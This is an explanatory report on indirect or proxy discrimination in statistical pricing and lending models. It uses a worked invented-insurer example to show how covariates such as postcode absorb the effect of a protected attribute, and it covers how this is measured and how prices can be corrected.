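# Indirect discrimination through proxy covariates, and why tests that change only the protected feature can miss it

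## Protected attributes, proxies and tests that change one feature

Banks, insurers and employers use statistical models to set prices and make decisions about people, and anti-discrimination law forbids them to treat someone worse because of race, sex or a similar characteristic. The simplest precaution is to leave the characteristic out of the model, but this often fails because other facts about a person carry some of the same information. Where ethnic groups live apart, for example, postcode predicts ethnicity fairly well, so a model that uses it can lead to higher prices or more refusals for one group without any record of ethnicity. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination when nothing justifies it. Computer scientists and actuaries more often use the term proxy discrimination, though the two terms differ slightly in meaning.

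A common fairness test is badly suited to finding indirect discrimination through proxies. The tester changes a person's protected characteristic, keeps everything else about them the same, and checks whether the model's output changes.

### The basic terms

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law or a policy forbids unjustified differences in treatment. For example, insurers in the European Union may not use sex to set prices (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2023, *Insurance pricing*). The UK's Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, including age, disability, race and religion (Legal Action Group, *Introduction and statutory machinery*). Which attributes are protected depends on lawmakers and social norms, and an attribute can be protected even though it predicts something useful. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2025) stresses in *Why The Proxy Problem Is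 So Hard* that the law restricts the use of race and sex even though they often help predict whether someone will repay a loan.

Any other input to a model is a covariate, such as income, the length of a credit history or the size of a car's engine. A covariate becomes a proxy when it carries information about a protected attribute. Hellman's example is a degree from Wellesley College, a women's college, which lets an employer make a good guess at an applicant's sex. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) explains that several covariates can also form a proxy together, even when none seems to reveal the attribute on its own. Being a proxy is a matter of degree, and many covariates are weak proxies because almost any two interesting facts about people correlate a little.

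An unaware model does not use the protected attribute as an input, either in training or in operation. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes an imaginary bank that trains such a model on twenty years of loan data containing nothing about skin colour. The model learns that people in one postcode have often defaulted, and the bank starts refusing applicants who live there. If most people in that postcode are of one racial origin, the refusals fall mainly on them. Zuiderveen Borgesius also describes a real case, in which the US company Princeton Review charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for online tutoring depending on the customer's area. Journalists found that customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to face the higher prices, whatever their income. The company probably did not intend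 this and may just have found areas where people would pay more.

Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment on the ground of a protected attribute. A landlord who turns away a tenant for being Black discriminates directly, and so does an insurer whose price formula contains a term for ethnicity. US law has a close equivalent in "disparate treatment". Indirect discrimination works through a rule that is the same for everybody. The EU's race equality directive, as quoted in Brightmine's *EU Race Discrimination Directive*, describes it as "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" that would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The University of Bristol gives the example of a dress code, which can disadvantage members of a religion. A rule can be indirectly discriminatory even if nobody intended the disadvantage. The nearest US term is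 "disparate impact". An organisation can defend such a rule by justifying it, according to the UK government's guide *Discrimination*, but direct discrimination is much harder to defend in law.

The group gap is the difference between two groups' average outcomes. If men at a firm earn 30,000 a year on average and women 27,000, the gap is 3,000. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, report a group gap in quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. Every quote was for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. Only the insurer and the address varied. The average quote was $482 a year in zip codes where at least half the residents were not white and $356 in the rest, a gap of $126, or about 35%.

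That gap is between areas rather than people, and it doesn't establish the cause. Some areas produce more claims, so Huang and Hooker adjusted for average local losses and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. A difference of $34 to $158 a year remained, depending on the insurer. The industry has objected that average local losses are a poor substitute for each company's own estimate of risk.

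An isolated perturbation changes the protected feature of an input, holds all the other inputs fixed and compares the two outputs. Anyone can try it on an online loan form that asks for the applicant's sex: fill it in, note the interest rate, go back, switch "male" to "female" and submit the form again. In symbols, let *p* be the protected value, *n* everything else about the applicant and *M* the model. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) defines a violation as a pair of valid inputs with

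*p* ≠ *p′* and *M*(*p*, *n*) ≠ *M*(*p′*, *n*).

The paper illustrates this with a small neural network that takes two numbers, the first of which is protected. The inputs (0, 5) and (6, 5) differ only in the protected number but produce different outputs, so the network fails the test.

Software engineers have built tools to find such pairs quickly. In the search methods that *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) describes, a program takes two records that differ only in the protected feature and varies their other features together, looking for values at which the outputs differ. Other tools translate the whole model into a mathematical problem for a solver. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) explains that the solver can either produce a violating pair or certify that none exists among the possible inputs. Such a certificate is much stronger evidence than a clean result on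 a thousand sample customers, but it guarantees only that changing the protected feature alone does not change the output.

### Three questions that people confuse

Someone who wants to know whether a model discriminates may be asking any of these:

- Does the output change when only the protected feature changes?
- Do the groups get different outcomes on average?
- Does a covariate influence the output because it stands in for the protected attribute?

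Changing only the protected feature tests that feature's own influence, and comparing group averages reveals a gap between groups, but neither can show whether a covariate is serving as a proxy. Tschantz surveyed earlier writers' definitions and found that they combined these ideas in different ways. One definition depended on whether a covariate could reveal the attribute, another on whether the model used the covariate for that reason, and another on whether the final decisions were associated with the attribute. Tschantz concluded that "proxy discrimination" refers to a cluster of related concerns and has no single clear definition.

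Changing only the protected attribute can reveal discrimination that a comparison of group averages misses, and the reverse is also true. For example, a lender might have two equally busy branches with the same mix of applicants, one of which adds ten points to every man's credit score while the other adds ten points to every woman's. Men and women then have the same average score, yet switching the sex on any application changes its score. Methods that perturb only the sensitive attribute are good at detecting this, but *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) notes that they typically report that individual violations exist and do not measure disparities between groups. According to *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, earlier research found that individual and group measures of fairness can be correlated, which may explain the temptation to use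 one in place of the other. However, a correlation across some set of models gives little assurance about a model that has no protected feature to perturb.

A price gap between groups can also exist without proxy discrimination. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair?*, construct a case in which an insurer's female customers are 35 years old on average and its male customers 45. Expected claims depend only on age and rise by one unit with each year. If the insurer charges everyone their expected claims, men pay 10 units more on average. The insurer is not using age to infer sex, because once it knows a customer's age, knowing their sex does not improve its forecast of average cost.

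A regulator could still object to the unequal averages. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* that a ban is problematic because the gap depends on who a company's customers are. A competitor whose male and female customers had the same spread of ages could use the identical price list and show no gap. A rule that prices must be statistically independent of the protected attribute would therefore stop one company from using a covariate that the other could keep using. This argument concerns what is workable in an insurance market, and it will not persuade anyone who thinks the unequal premiums are wrong in themselves.

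Proxy discrimination can even narrow the gap between groups. In the 2024 paper's second example, health insurance costs rise with age and the male customers are again older. Women between 20 and 40 cost more than their age alone would suggest, because of possible pregnancy, and men cost somewhat less. If a model doesn't include sex as an input, youth becomes a proxy for being female and raises the price, while older age becomes a proxy for being male and lowers it. This partly cancels the extra that men would pay for being older. When age and sex are strongly correlated, removing the proxy effect widens the gap between men's and women's average premiums.

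"Standing in" is harder to define. Correlation alone is not enough. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele. The result correlates with race, but if a model uses it to predict sickle cell anaemia, it seems odd to call the test a proxy for race, because race has much less to do with the disease than the test result does.

Hellman takes an example at the other extreme from the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz. A life insurer is barred from using genetic information, so its model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because it correlates with the genes, so it would predict nothing among people with the same genetic predisposition. Prince and Schwarcz reserve the word "proxy" for covariates like this one. Hellman objects that their definition excludes zip codes. A zip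 code correlates with wealth and income as well as race, so it would still predict loan repayment to a significant degree after a lender had controlled for race. Hellman argues that no statistical definition can determine by itself which traits are proxies, because calling a trait a proxy means that people should judge its use as they would judge the use of the protected trait.

That may be right about the moral question, but for measurement, we can get around the zip code problem by dividing up each covariate's influence instead of sorting covariates into proxies and non-proxies. A zip code may affect a premium partly through local accident rates and partly through what it reveals about race. On this approach, proxy discrimination is the part of a covariate's influence on a decision that exists because the covariate stands in for the protected attribute.

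Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, similarly treat this as a form of omitted variable bias, in which the variables correlated with an omitted relevant variable absorb some of its effect. Their definition doesn't require a causal theory, but it does require an estimate of what members of each group would cost at every value of the covariates. Someone therefore has to collect or reconstruct the protected attribute to check for discrimination.

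### An invented insurer

The following small example uses invented figures, with costs fixed rather than estimated. An insurer has 100 customers, 50 in group A and 50 in group B, who live in two postcodes, North and South. The South is home to 80% of group B and 20% of group A.

| Group | Postcode | Customers | Expected yearly claims per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 40 | 100 |
| A | South | 10 | 120 |
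| B | North | 10 | 200 |
| B | South | 40 | 220 |

Group membership is the protected attribute and postcode is the only covariate. Living in the South adds 20 to a customer's expected claims in either group, perhaps because the traffic is worse there, so an insurer has an ordinary business reason to use postcode. Belonging to group B adds 100 in either postcode, for reasons the example leaves open. Because the group effect is five times as large, it will be easy to notice if some of it is included in the price for a postcode.

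The isolated perturbation test is whether the price for a customer in the North changes when she is relabelled from A to B and stays in the North. The group gap is the average price for the 50 members of B minus the average for the 50 members of A. For the proxy question, postcode by itself accounts for a price difference of 20. If the insurer prices to expected claims and still charges Southerners over 20 more than Northerners, the excess must come from using postcode as a proxy for group membership.

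Now suppose that the insurer deletes group membership from its data and sets prices from the postcode alone. A tester switches the group of each of the 100 customers, keeps the postcode the same and requests a new quote. Every quote stays the same because the price formula doesn't use group membership. A solver would certify this result for every possible customer. The insurer therefore passes the isolated perturbation test, even though its prices depend on postcode and four-fifths of group B still live in the South.

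## How income, postcode and other covariates reveal group membership

For the invented insurer, postcode helps predict group membership because the two groups mostly live in different areas. Real covariates help predict it for that reason and several others.

### Why covariates carry protected information

Because of residential segregation, an address can help predict a person's race. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau measured how well in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), based on 190,435 mortgage applications from people who had reported their race. It estimated each applicant's chance of being Black using only the racial make-up of the area around their address. If you pick one Black applicant and one applicant who is not Black at random, the Black applicant has the higher estimate about 90% of the time, compared with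 50% for random guessing. Statisticians call this measure the area under the curve (AUC) and write it as 0.90.

Education and income also indicate group membership, because schooling and pay are unequal across groups. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in 2018 survey data from California, people who gave their race as "some other race" made up about 12% of the sample but about 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Working hours affect pay and can also indicate sex. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car insurer whose model uses part-time work as a proxy for being a woman.

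Past exclusion from credit is another cause. The best-known form is redlining, in which US financial firms refused to serve mainly African American areas. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) treats it as the standard example of deliberate proxy discrimination. People who are refused credit have less chance to build a record of repaid loans, so a later model that rewards such records may also pick up race. Whether someone applies for a mortgage also gives some information about their race or ethnicity. In 2010, by the CFPB's count, Hispanic people were 14% of US adults but 7% of mortgage applicants, and Black people were 12% of adults but 6% of applicants. These figures don't separate the effect of past refusals from that of differences in income, wealth or age.

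Other covariates are directly linked to the attribute. Pregnancy is linked to sex, the words "husband" and "wife" indicate sex by definition, and nobody aged 25 has a thirty-year credit history. The law can also create such a link. Weerts and colleagues point out that marital status carries information about sexual orientation in a country that bans same-sex marriage. More equal schools and neighbourhoods would do little to weaken these links.

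### Redundant encoding

Computer scientists use the term "redundant encoding" when other data duplicate the information in a protected attribute. In an early account of the problem, *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues argued that deleting the fields for "sex" and "interested in" from a gay man's Facebook profile would almost surely not hide his orientation, because an informal study had found that the preferences of a man's male friends could reveal it. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, quoted by Zuiderveen Borgesius, explained that this is hard to fix because withholding the revealing variables often means withholding facts relevant to the decision.

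A name on a CV can reveal gender by itself, while a person's browsing history reveals it only through many visits, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes. Weerts and colleagues call these simple and complex proxies. Their example of a complex proxy is a boys' school that began to admit girls in a particular year. Anyone who attended the school and is old enough to have left before then must be a man. Attendance alone reveals little about a person's sex once many women have graduated, and age alone also reveals little.

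Combinations of covariates can still reveal group membership after someone has removed all the obvious proxies. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness Under Unawareness Setting*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to predict gender from the other columns of the Adult dataset, a common benchmark drawn from the 1994 US census. The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.94, which is unsurprising because one of those columns identified people as husbands or wives.

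They then removed age, race, marital status and every feature that correlated above 0.35 with any sensitive attribute. Six features remained: education, occupation, type of employer, weekly hours, capital gains and capital losses. The best classifier still had an AUC of 0.80. It guessed the gender of about 75% of people correctly, compared with 68% for always guessing "male". So it ranked people quite well by how likely they were to be men, but was much worse at identifying any one person's gender.

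### Estimating race from a surname and an address

US lenders generally may not ask about race when someone applies for a car loan or other non-mortgage credit. To check these loans for discrimination, regulators have estimated applicants' race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which shows how much two ordinary facts, a person's surname and address, reveal about their race.

The calculation starts with a census list of 151,671 surnames, which covers about 90% of the US population and gives the racial breakdown of each name. It then updates that breakdown using the person's address. For a surname *s*, a place *g* and a racial group *r*, the formula is

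P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups.

P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with surname *s* who belong to racial group *r*, and P(*g* | *r*) is the share of that group's members who live in place *g*. The CFPB gives the example of someone called Smith who lives in California. The example is easier to follow if we imagine 10,000 Smiths, with those in each racial group spread across the country in the same way as the group as a whole.

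| Group | Smiths out of 10,000 | Share of group living in California | Expected Smiths in California | Share of California's Smiths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7,335 | 7.91% | 580 | 72.0% |
| Black | 2,222 | 6.03% | 134 | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 156 | 27.76% | 43 | 5.4% |
| Multiracial | 163 | 17.52% | 29 | 3.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 40 | 33.35% | 13 | 1.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 85 | 7.86% | 7 | 0.8% |

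About 806 of the 10,000 Smiths would live in California, and 134 of those would be Black. Learning that a Smith lives in California therefore lowers the chance that they are Black from 22.2% to 16.6%, and more than triples the chance that they are Hispanic. The CFPB uses much smaller areas than states, which shift the estimate much further.

The formula assumes that surname and address are independent among people of the same race. Its estimates would be inaccurate if, for example, Black people called Jones clustered in one neighbourhood more than other Black people did. An extended version adds first names and needs the same assumption about them, as *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains.

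The CFPB compared the estimates with the race that mortgage applicants had reported. These are the AUCs:

| Reported group | Address only | Surname only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Black | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Hispanic | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Surname is the main predictor of whether an applicant is Hispanic or Asian. Address matters more for identifying Black applicants, and combining it with surname helps considerably. Neither is a good predictor of whether an applicant is American Indian. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) likewise found poor relative accuracy for small subpopulations.

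A method with a high AUC can still misclassify many individuals. In the CFPB's counts, about 40% of the applicants who reported being Black received an estimated probability of being Black below one half. *STRATA* (2025) reports that the method classified about 85% of people in Florida voter records correctly, but an overall figure can hide larger errors for particular groups. Such errors can distort an audit. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) found that these errors made racial gaps in small-business loan approval look 43% smaller.

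### Three ways to measure proxy capacity

Proxy capacity is how well someone could recover the protected attribute from one or more covariates. US lenders already have to judge this. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Lenders commonly check whether a model's features make intuitive sense as measures of creditworthiness, and then whether any is "highly correlated with a prohibited basis". Many keep green, yellow and red lists of features, banning red ones from models and requiring further analysis of yellow ones. The researchers also heard a complaint, which Sharma quotes, that regulators offer "no concrete, crispy, guidance" on where to draw the lines.

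Correlation is the simplest measure. In the invented insurer's data, the correlation between living in the South and belonging to group B is 0.6, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The usual kind of correlation captures only linear relationships. If members of a group were concentrated among people with middle incomes, the correlation between income and membership could be close to zero, even though income would help predict membership.

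Mutual information doesn't have this limitation. It measures how much knowing the covariate reduces uncertainty about the attribute:

*I* = the sum over all pairs (*x*, *z*) of P(*x*, *z*) × log₂[P(*x*, *z*) ÷ (P(*x*) × P(*z*))].

Here *x* is a value of the covariate and *z* is a value of the attribute. For the invented insurer, there is one bit of uncertainty about a customer's group, and knowing the postcode removes 0.28 bits of it.

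Mutual information is an average over a column's values, so it can be low even when some of those values are very revealing. Weerts and colleagues measured it between sex and the "relationship" column in the Adult data and got 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet 19,715 of the 19,716 husbands were male, and 2,328 of the 2,331 wives were female. The score was low because the column's other values, such as "not in family", are weak indicators of a person's sex.

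The third option is to train a classifier to predict the attribute from the covariates, as Cornacchia and colleagues did. For the invented insurer, guessing "group B" for every Southerner and "group A" for every Northerner is right 80% of the time. Unlike the other two measures in their usual form, a classifier can use many covariates at once. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the one being examined. A linear model might fail to predict someone's sex from covariates that a neural network could use to predict it.

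### Sharma's test for a revealing region

In November 2026, Sharma proposed testing a feature by its most revealing part instead of averaging over the whole feature. Sharma works for Upstart, a US company that runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patent applications pending on some of the methods, so it has a commercial interest in them.

The tester first divides the feature's values into regions. Each category of a categorical feature can be a region, and a numerical feature such as income can be split into, say, ten bands with equal numbers of people. The tester then calculates the protected group's share of the people in each region. If the highest share reaches a threshold *T*, the feature counts as a proxy.

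An obvious choice would be to set *T* at 95% for every group, but this would be much more demanding for small groups than for large ones. To see why, let *π* be the group's share of the population, and let *B* be how many times more common a region is among members than among non-members. (This *B* is a number and has nothing to do with the invented group B.) Statisticians call it a Bayes factor, and it measures the strength of the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone in the region is a member are

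share ÷ (1 − share) = *B* × *π* ÷ (1 − *π*).

A share of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If the group is half the population, the odds start at 1 to 1, so the region must have *B* = 19. If the group is 3% of the population, the odds start at 3 to 97, and the region needs a *B* of about 614. If the group is 80% of the population, a *B* of 4.75 is enough. A feature could therefore be strong evidence that someone belongs to a small minority and still fall well short of the 95% cut-off.

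Sharma instead fixes *B* and lets the threshold vary. Solving the equation for the share gives

*T* = *Bπ* ÷ (1 − *π* + *Bπ*).

With *B* = 19, the threshold is still 95% for a group that makes up half the population, but it falls to 37% for a group that makes up 3%.

In the running example, 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in the South, so living there has a Bayes factor of *B* = 4 for group B. Because the groups are equal in size, 80% of Southerners are in group B. If the insurer requires *B* = 19 to call a feature a proxy, the threshold is 95% and postcode passes. If it requires *B* = 3, the threshold is 75% and postcode counts as a proxy. Sharma uses both values and leaves the choice to the lender, which gives a company checking its own model a lot of discretion. Sharma suggests that the lender look at the Bayes factors of features that people already accept, such as credit scores.

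The test also needs good data on who belongs to which group. In small regions a high share can arise by chance, so Sharma recommends comparing *T* with a cautious lower estimate of the share. If the lender has only estimates of race, errors in them pull every region's share towards the population average. In one of Sharma's illustrations, a region that is actually 95% one group appears to be 86%. A lender can lower the threshold to allow for this, but the correction fails if the lender also used the tested feature to estimate race. Surname geocoding uses addresses, so a lender that relies on it cannot properly test postcode, one of the features it would most want to check.

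### What the experiments found

Sharma first tried the test on artificial data in which 20% of people belonged to the protected group. One feature became steadily more revealing as its value rose. Another was revealing only in a narrow band near the middle. The third was a yes-or-no feature whose revealing value applied to 1% of people. Sharma gave all three the same strength, *B* = 19, which puts the threshold at 0.826.

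| Feature | Highest group share | Mutual information | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.81 | 0.204 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Narrow band | 0.78 | 0.098 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Rare value | 0.74 | 0.009 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

The highest group share is similar in each row, while the other measures show almost no link to the group for at least one of the features. This is partly because Sharma set each feature's strength by fixing the group share in its most revealing region, which is also what the test measures. The comparison also puts AUC at a disadvantage, because for numerical features Sharma calculated it by ranking people by the feature's raw value. A decision tree that picked out the narrow band would have an AUC of about 0.70. The rare value is a more convincing case, because it affects so few people that it barely changes any average.

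On the Adult data, with *B* = 19, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. It also flagged work in private households, where 94% of workers were women. Only 58% of the 92 people born in Japan were Asian or Pacific Islander, but the test flagged being born there as a proxy for that group because the group made up just 3% of the whole dataset. Mutual information ranked "born in the United States" above every country the test flagged for this group, but that feature is informative only because people born in the United States were less likely to belong to it.

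### Adjusting a feature instead of deleting it

Lenders usually remove a feature once they decide it is a proxy, which makes their predictions worse if the feature was useful. Sharma suggests altering the feature instead. For example, a lender could cap the length of credit history so that very long histories no longer identify older people, while still distinguishing a two-year history from a ten-year one.

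The paper's "feature adjuster" automates this. It is a second model that uses a person's other features to calculate a number to add to the proxy. It is trained to reduce the highest group share in any region while keeping its corrections small. Training requires data on group membership, but running the finished adjuster does not.

In the artificial data, every feature that had counted as a proxy passed the test after adjustment. When the proxy was a strong predictor, the adjusted version kept between 68% and 90% of the accuracy that the lender would have lost by deleting it. Sharma then tried the adjuster on the Californian survey data, in a model predicting whether someone earns over $50,000. With *B* = 3, education only just counted as a proxy for "some other race", at 0.29 against a threshold of 0.28. One version of the adjuster lowered the highest share to 0.16 and kept about 77% of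 education's contribution to accuracy. Adding random noise to education removed most of that contribution before the share had fallen nearly as far. Education added little to the model's accuracy, though, since deleting it lowered the AUC only from 0.896 to 0.887.

Information about group membership may still be available to the lender's model after an adjusted feature passes the test. The model also receives the features the adjuster uses to calculate each correction, so a flexible enough model could in principle subtract the correction and recover the original value. Sharma does not claim that an adjusted feature satisfies anti-discrimination law.

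### Combinations and unused information

A test that examines one feature at a time can pass a set of features that together reveal group membership. Suppose the invented insurer had three covariates like postcode, independent of one another within each group, and each had a value with *B* = 4 for group B. Each covariate would pass a test with a threshold of *B* = 19. But Bayes factors from independent evidence multiply, so a customer with all three values would have a combined *B* of 64 and a 98% chance of belonging to group B.

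Sharma acknowledges this limit and says lenders should also check for unequal outcomes between groups. A classifier trained on all the covariates would detect the combination, but identifying the responsible features is harder. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of features, and Weerts and colleagues warn that searching many of them will turn up some apparent proxies by chance. Removing the proxies that people recognise may not help much. Prince and Schwarcz argue that an AI system will then find less intuitive ones.

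High proxy capacity also doesn't show that a model uses the information. Weerts and colleagues give the example of photographs of faces, from which a modern model could probably predict skin colour, though not every face recognition system necessarily uses that information to anyone's disadvantage. A model may give a proxy no weight because it doesn't help with the prediction or because another feature predicts better. To check whether a model uses a proxy, they suggest changing the proxy itself and seeing whether the output changes. If the invented insurer charged all 100 customers the average expected claim of 160, postcode would still reveal as much about group membership but wouldn't affect anyone's price.

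## How a model that never sees the protected attribute still uses it

After the invented insurer deletes group membership from its data, only postcode is left, so it charges each customer the average claims of everyone in the same postcode. In the North, 40 customers cost 100 a year and 10 cost 200, an average of 120. In the South, 10 customers cost 120 and 40 cost 220, an average of 200. Southerners therefore pay 80 more than Northerners, even though living in the South adds only 20 to anyone's expected claims. The other 60 comes from group membership, because most Southerners belong to group B, whose members have higher claims.

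The insurer only calculated averages, which depend on who lives in each postcode. It never guessed which group anyone belonged to. A machine learning model with hundreds of covariates does much the same, without being programmed to look for ethnicity or sex.

### How covariates absorb the missing effect

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, describe this with a short formula. Let *x* be a customer's covariates and *d* their protected attribute, and let μ(*x*, *d*) be the expected claims of customers who share both. A model that lacks *d* but otherwise predicts as well as possible will charge

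μ(*x*) = the sum over all groups *d* of μ(*x*, *d*) × P(*d* | *x*).

P(*d* | *x*) is the share of customers with covariates *x* who belong to group *d*. The average for a postcode is the sum of its groups' averages, each multiplied by that group's share of customers there. For the South, this is 120 × 0.2 + 220 × 0.8 = 200.

The better a covariate predicts the protected attribute, the more of the attribute's effect it absorbs. A Southerner is 60 percentage points more likely than a Northerner to belong to group B, and belonging to B adds 100, so the South's price rises by an extra 60. If both postcodes had the same mix of groups, there would be no extra. If the postcodes were completely segregated, the extra would be the full 100, and the insurer would charge the same prices as if it knew everyone's group.

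Real models only approximate μ(*x*), but more data and a more flexible model usually bring them closer to it, so improving a model's accuracy does not solve the problem. Lindholm and colleagues showed this with neural networks trained on 100,000 simulated health insurance customers. Only women aged 20 to 40 had birth-related costs, and smoking did not affect those costs. About 80% of the smokers were women. When the networks had gender as an input, they correctly ignored smoking in predicting birth-related costs. When the researchers removed gender and retrained them, the networks predicted higher birth-related costs for smokers.

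### The same effect in a regression

In linear regression, this is omitted-variable bias. Let *Y* be a customer's claims, let *X* be 1 for a Southerner and 0 for a Northerner, and let *D* be 1 for a member of group B and 0 for a member of A. The full relationship is

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*X* + β₂*D* + error,

where β₁ is 20 and β₂ is 100. Postcode also predicts group membership:

*D* = α₀ + α₁*X* + error,

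where α₁ is 0.6. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the coefficient on postcode when the insurer leaves out *D*. It is β₁ + α₁β₂, or 20 + 0.6 × 100 = 80.

*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), a law review article about risk scores in criminal justice, uses similar equations and an invented group of 50 Black and 50 white defendants. In this group, 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have a criminal record. In a regression that includes race, having a record adds 54 percentage points to the predicted chance of missing a court date, and being Black adds 33. If the court leaves race out, the effect of a record rises to about 71 points by the formula above. The extra 17 points are part of the effect of race, and the model adds them to the prediction for every defendant with a record, including white defendants.

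If the insurer knows only a person's postcode, 200 is the best estimate of a Southerner's claims, so the larger coefficient is correct for forecasting. A developer who checks only the model's accuracy will therefore find nothing wrong. The coefficient is misleading only as a measure of how much living in the South adds to a person's claims.

The formula also doesn't explain why one group costs more. According to the same article, the Virginia Sentencing Commission found that race strongly predicted reoffending but left it out of its risk score, reasoning that race was "standing in" for things that are hard to measure, such as economic deprivation and limited job opportunities. If a model included direct measures of the underlying causes, the protected attribute would add less to its predictions, and the other covariates would pick up less of that attribute's effect. Lindholm and colleagues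 similarly suggest that car insurers that cannot use gender could record how people drive, although that raises privacy concerns.

### What deletion does to the gap

With postcode prices of 120 and 200, members of A pay 136 on average and members of B pay 184, a gap of 48. Members of B are 60 percentage points more likely to live in the South, so the gap includes 60% of each part of the Southern surcharge. The real postcode effect of 20 contributes 12, and the absorbed group effect of 60 contributes the other 36, which is proxy discrimination.

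If the insurer had kept group membership as an input and charged everyone their expected claims, group A would have paid 104 on average and group B 216, a gap of 112. Deleting the attribute therefore more than halves the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

How well deletion works depends heavily on how segregated the postcodes are. The proxy part is 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36, where 0.6 appears twice because it determines both how much of the group effect enters the South's price and how much more often members of B pay that price. If 95% of each group lived in its own postcode instead of 80%, the proxy part would be 81, and if only 65% did, it would be 9. Deletion is a reasonable remedy only when the remaining covariates together are weak predictors of group membership.

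Proxy discrimination raises the average price for B relative to A, but the people it overcharges most in this example belong to A. The ten members of A who live in the South are expected to cost 120 each but pay 200, because most of their neighbours belong to B. The ten members of B in the North are expected to cost 200 each but pay only 120.

### A price without the proxy effect

Lindholm and colleagues propose a benchmark, which they call the discrimination-free price:

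*h*(*x*) = the sum over all groups *d* of μ(*x*, *d*) × P(*d*).

The only change from the earlier formula is that P(*d*), the group's share of all customers, replaces P(*d* | *x*), its share of customers with those covariates. The insurer first fits a model that includes the protected attribute. It then calculates what each customer would pay as a member of each group. It averages these amounts using the same weights for everybody, so living in the South no longer makes a customer count as more likely to belong to B.

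In the running example, each group makes up half of the customers. The price in the North is 100 × 0.5 + 200 × 0.5 = 150, and the price in the South is 120 × 0.5 + 220 × 0.5 = 170. The difference of 20 is the amount that living in the South itself adds.

| Customers | Number | Expected claims | Unaware price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, North | 40 | 100 | 120 | 150 |
| A, South | 10 | 120 | 200 | 170 |
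| B, North | 10 | 200 | 120 | 150 |
| B, South | 40 | 220 | 200 | 170 |
| Average for A | 50 | 104 | 136 | 154 |
| Average for B | 50 | 216 | 184 | 166 |
| Gap between groups | | 112 | 48 | 12 |

The remaining gap of 12 exists because more members of B live where claims are higher for everyone.

Lindholm and colleagues also work through an illustrative health insurer. Women make up 85% of its smokers but 30% of its non-smokers, and women claim more often whether or not they smoke. When the insurer ignores gender, it predicts 0.229 claims for a smoker and 0.176 for a non-smoker. The discrimination-free predictions are 0.200 and 0.184. The difference between smokers and non-smokers shrinks from 0.053 to 0.016, so about 70% of the apparent effect of smoking was an effect of gender.

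A proxy effect can also hide part of a covariate's real effect, as it did when older age was a proxy for being male. If most smokers had been men, removing the proxy effect would have raised the price for smokers.

The new prices may not add up to total expected claims. They do in the running example, where both totals are 16,000, because belonging to B adds 100 in either postcode. In the smoking example, the effect of gender differs between smokers and non-smokers, and the prices cover only 110.77 of 112 claims. To make up the shortfall, the insurer can add the same amount to every price or raise all prices by the same percentage. It can also change the weights, since any weights remove the proxy effect as long as they are the same for every customer. Here, giving women a weight of 48.3% instead of their actual share of 44.8% brings the total to 112.

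A more serious problem is that the method works worst for the strongest proxies, those that reveal the attribute perfectly. To price a policy for someone with a degree from a women's college, the insurer would need the expected claims of men with such a degree, and no such men exist. The insurer can drop the covariate, or it can assume that expected claims differ between men and women by the same amount as they do among people with other degrees, but no data could test that assumption.

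Lindholm and colleagues use "discrimination-free" in a narrow, statistical sense and do not claim that it matches the law of any country. Their method does not try to correct for past injustice, and it would work the same way if the labels "woman" and "man" were swapped.

### The earlier version

In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) had already proposed a procedure that Lindholm and colleagues call "essentially the same". Pope and Sydnor wanted an alternative to banning disputed variables such as zip codes and credit scores.

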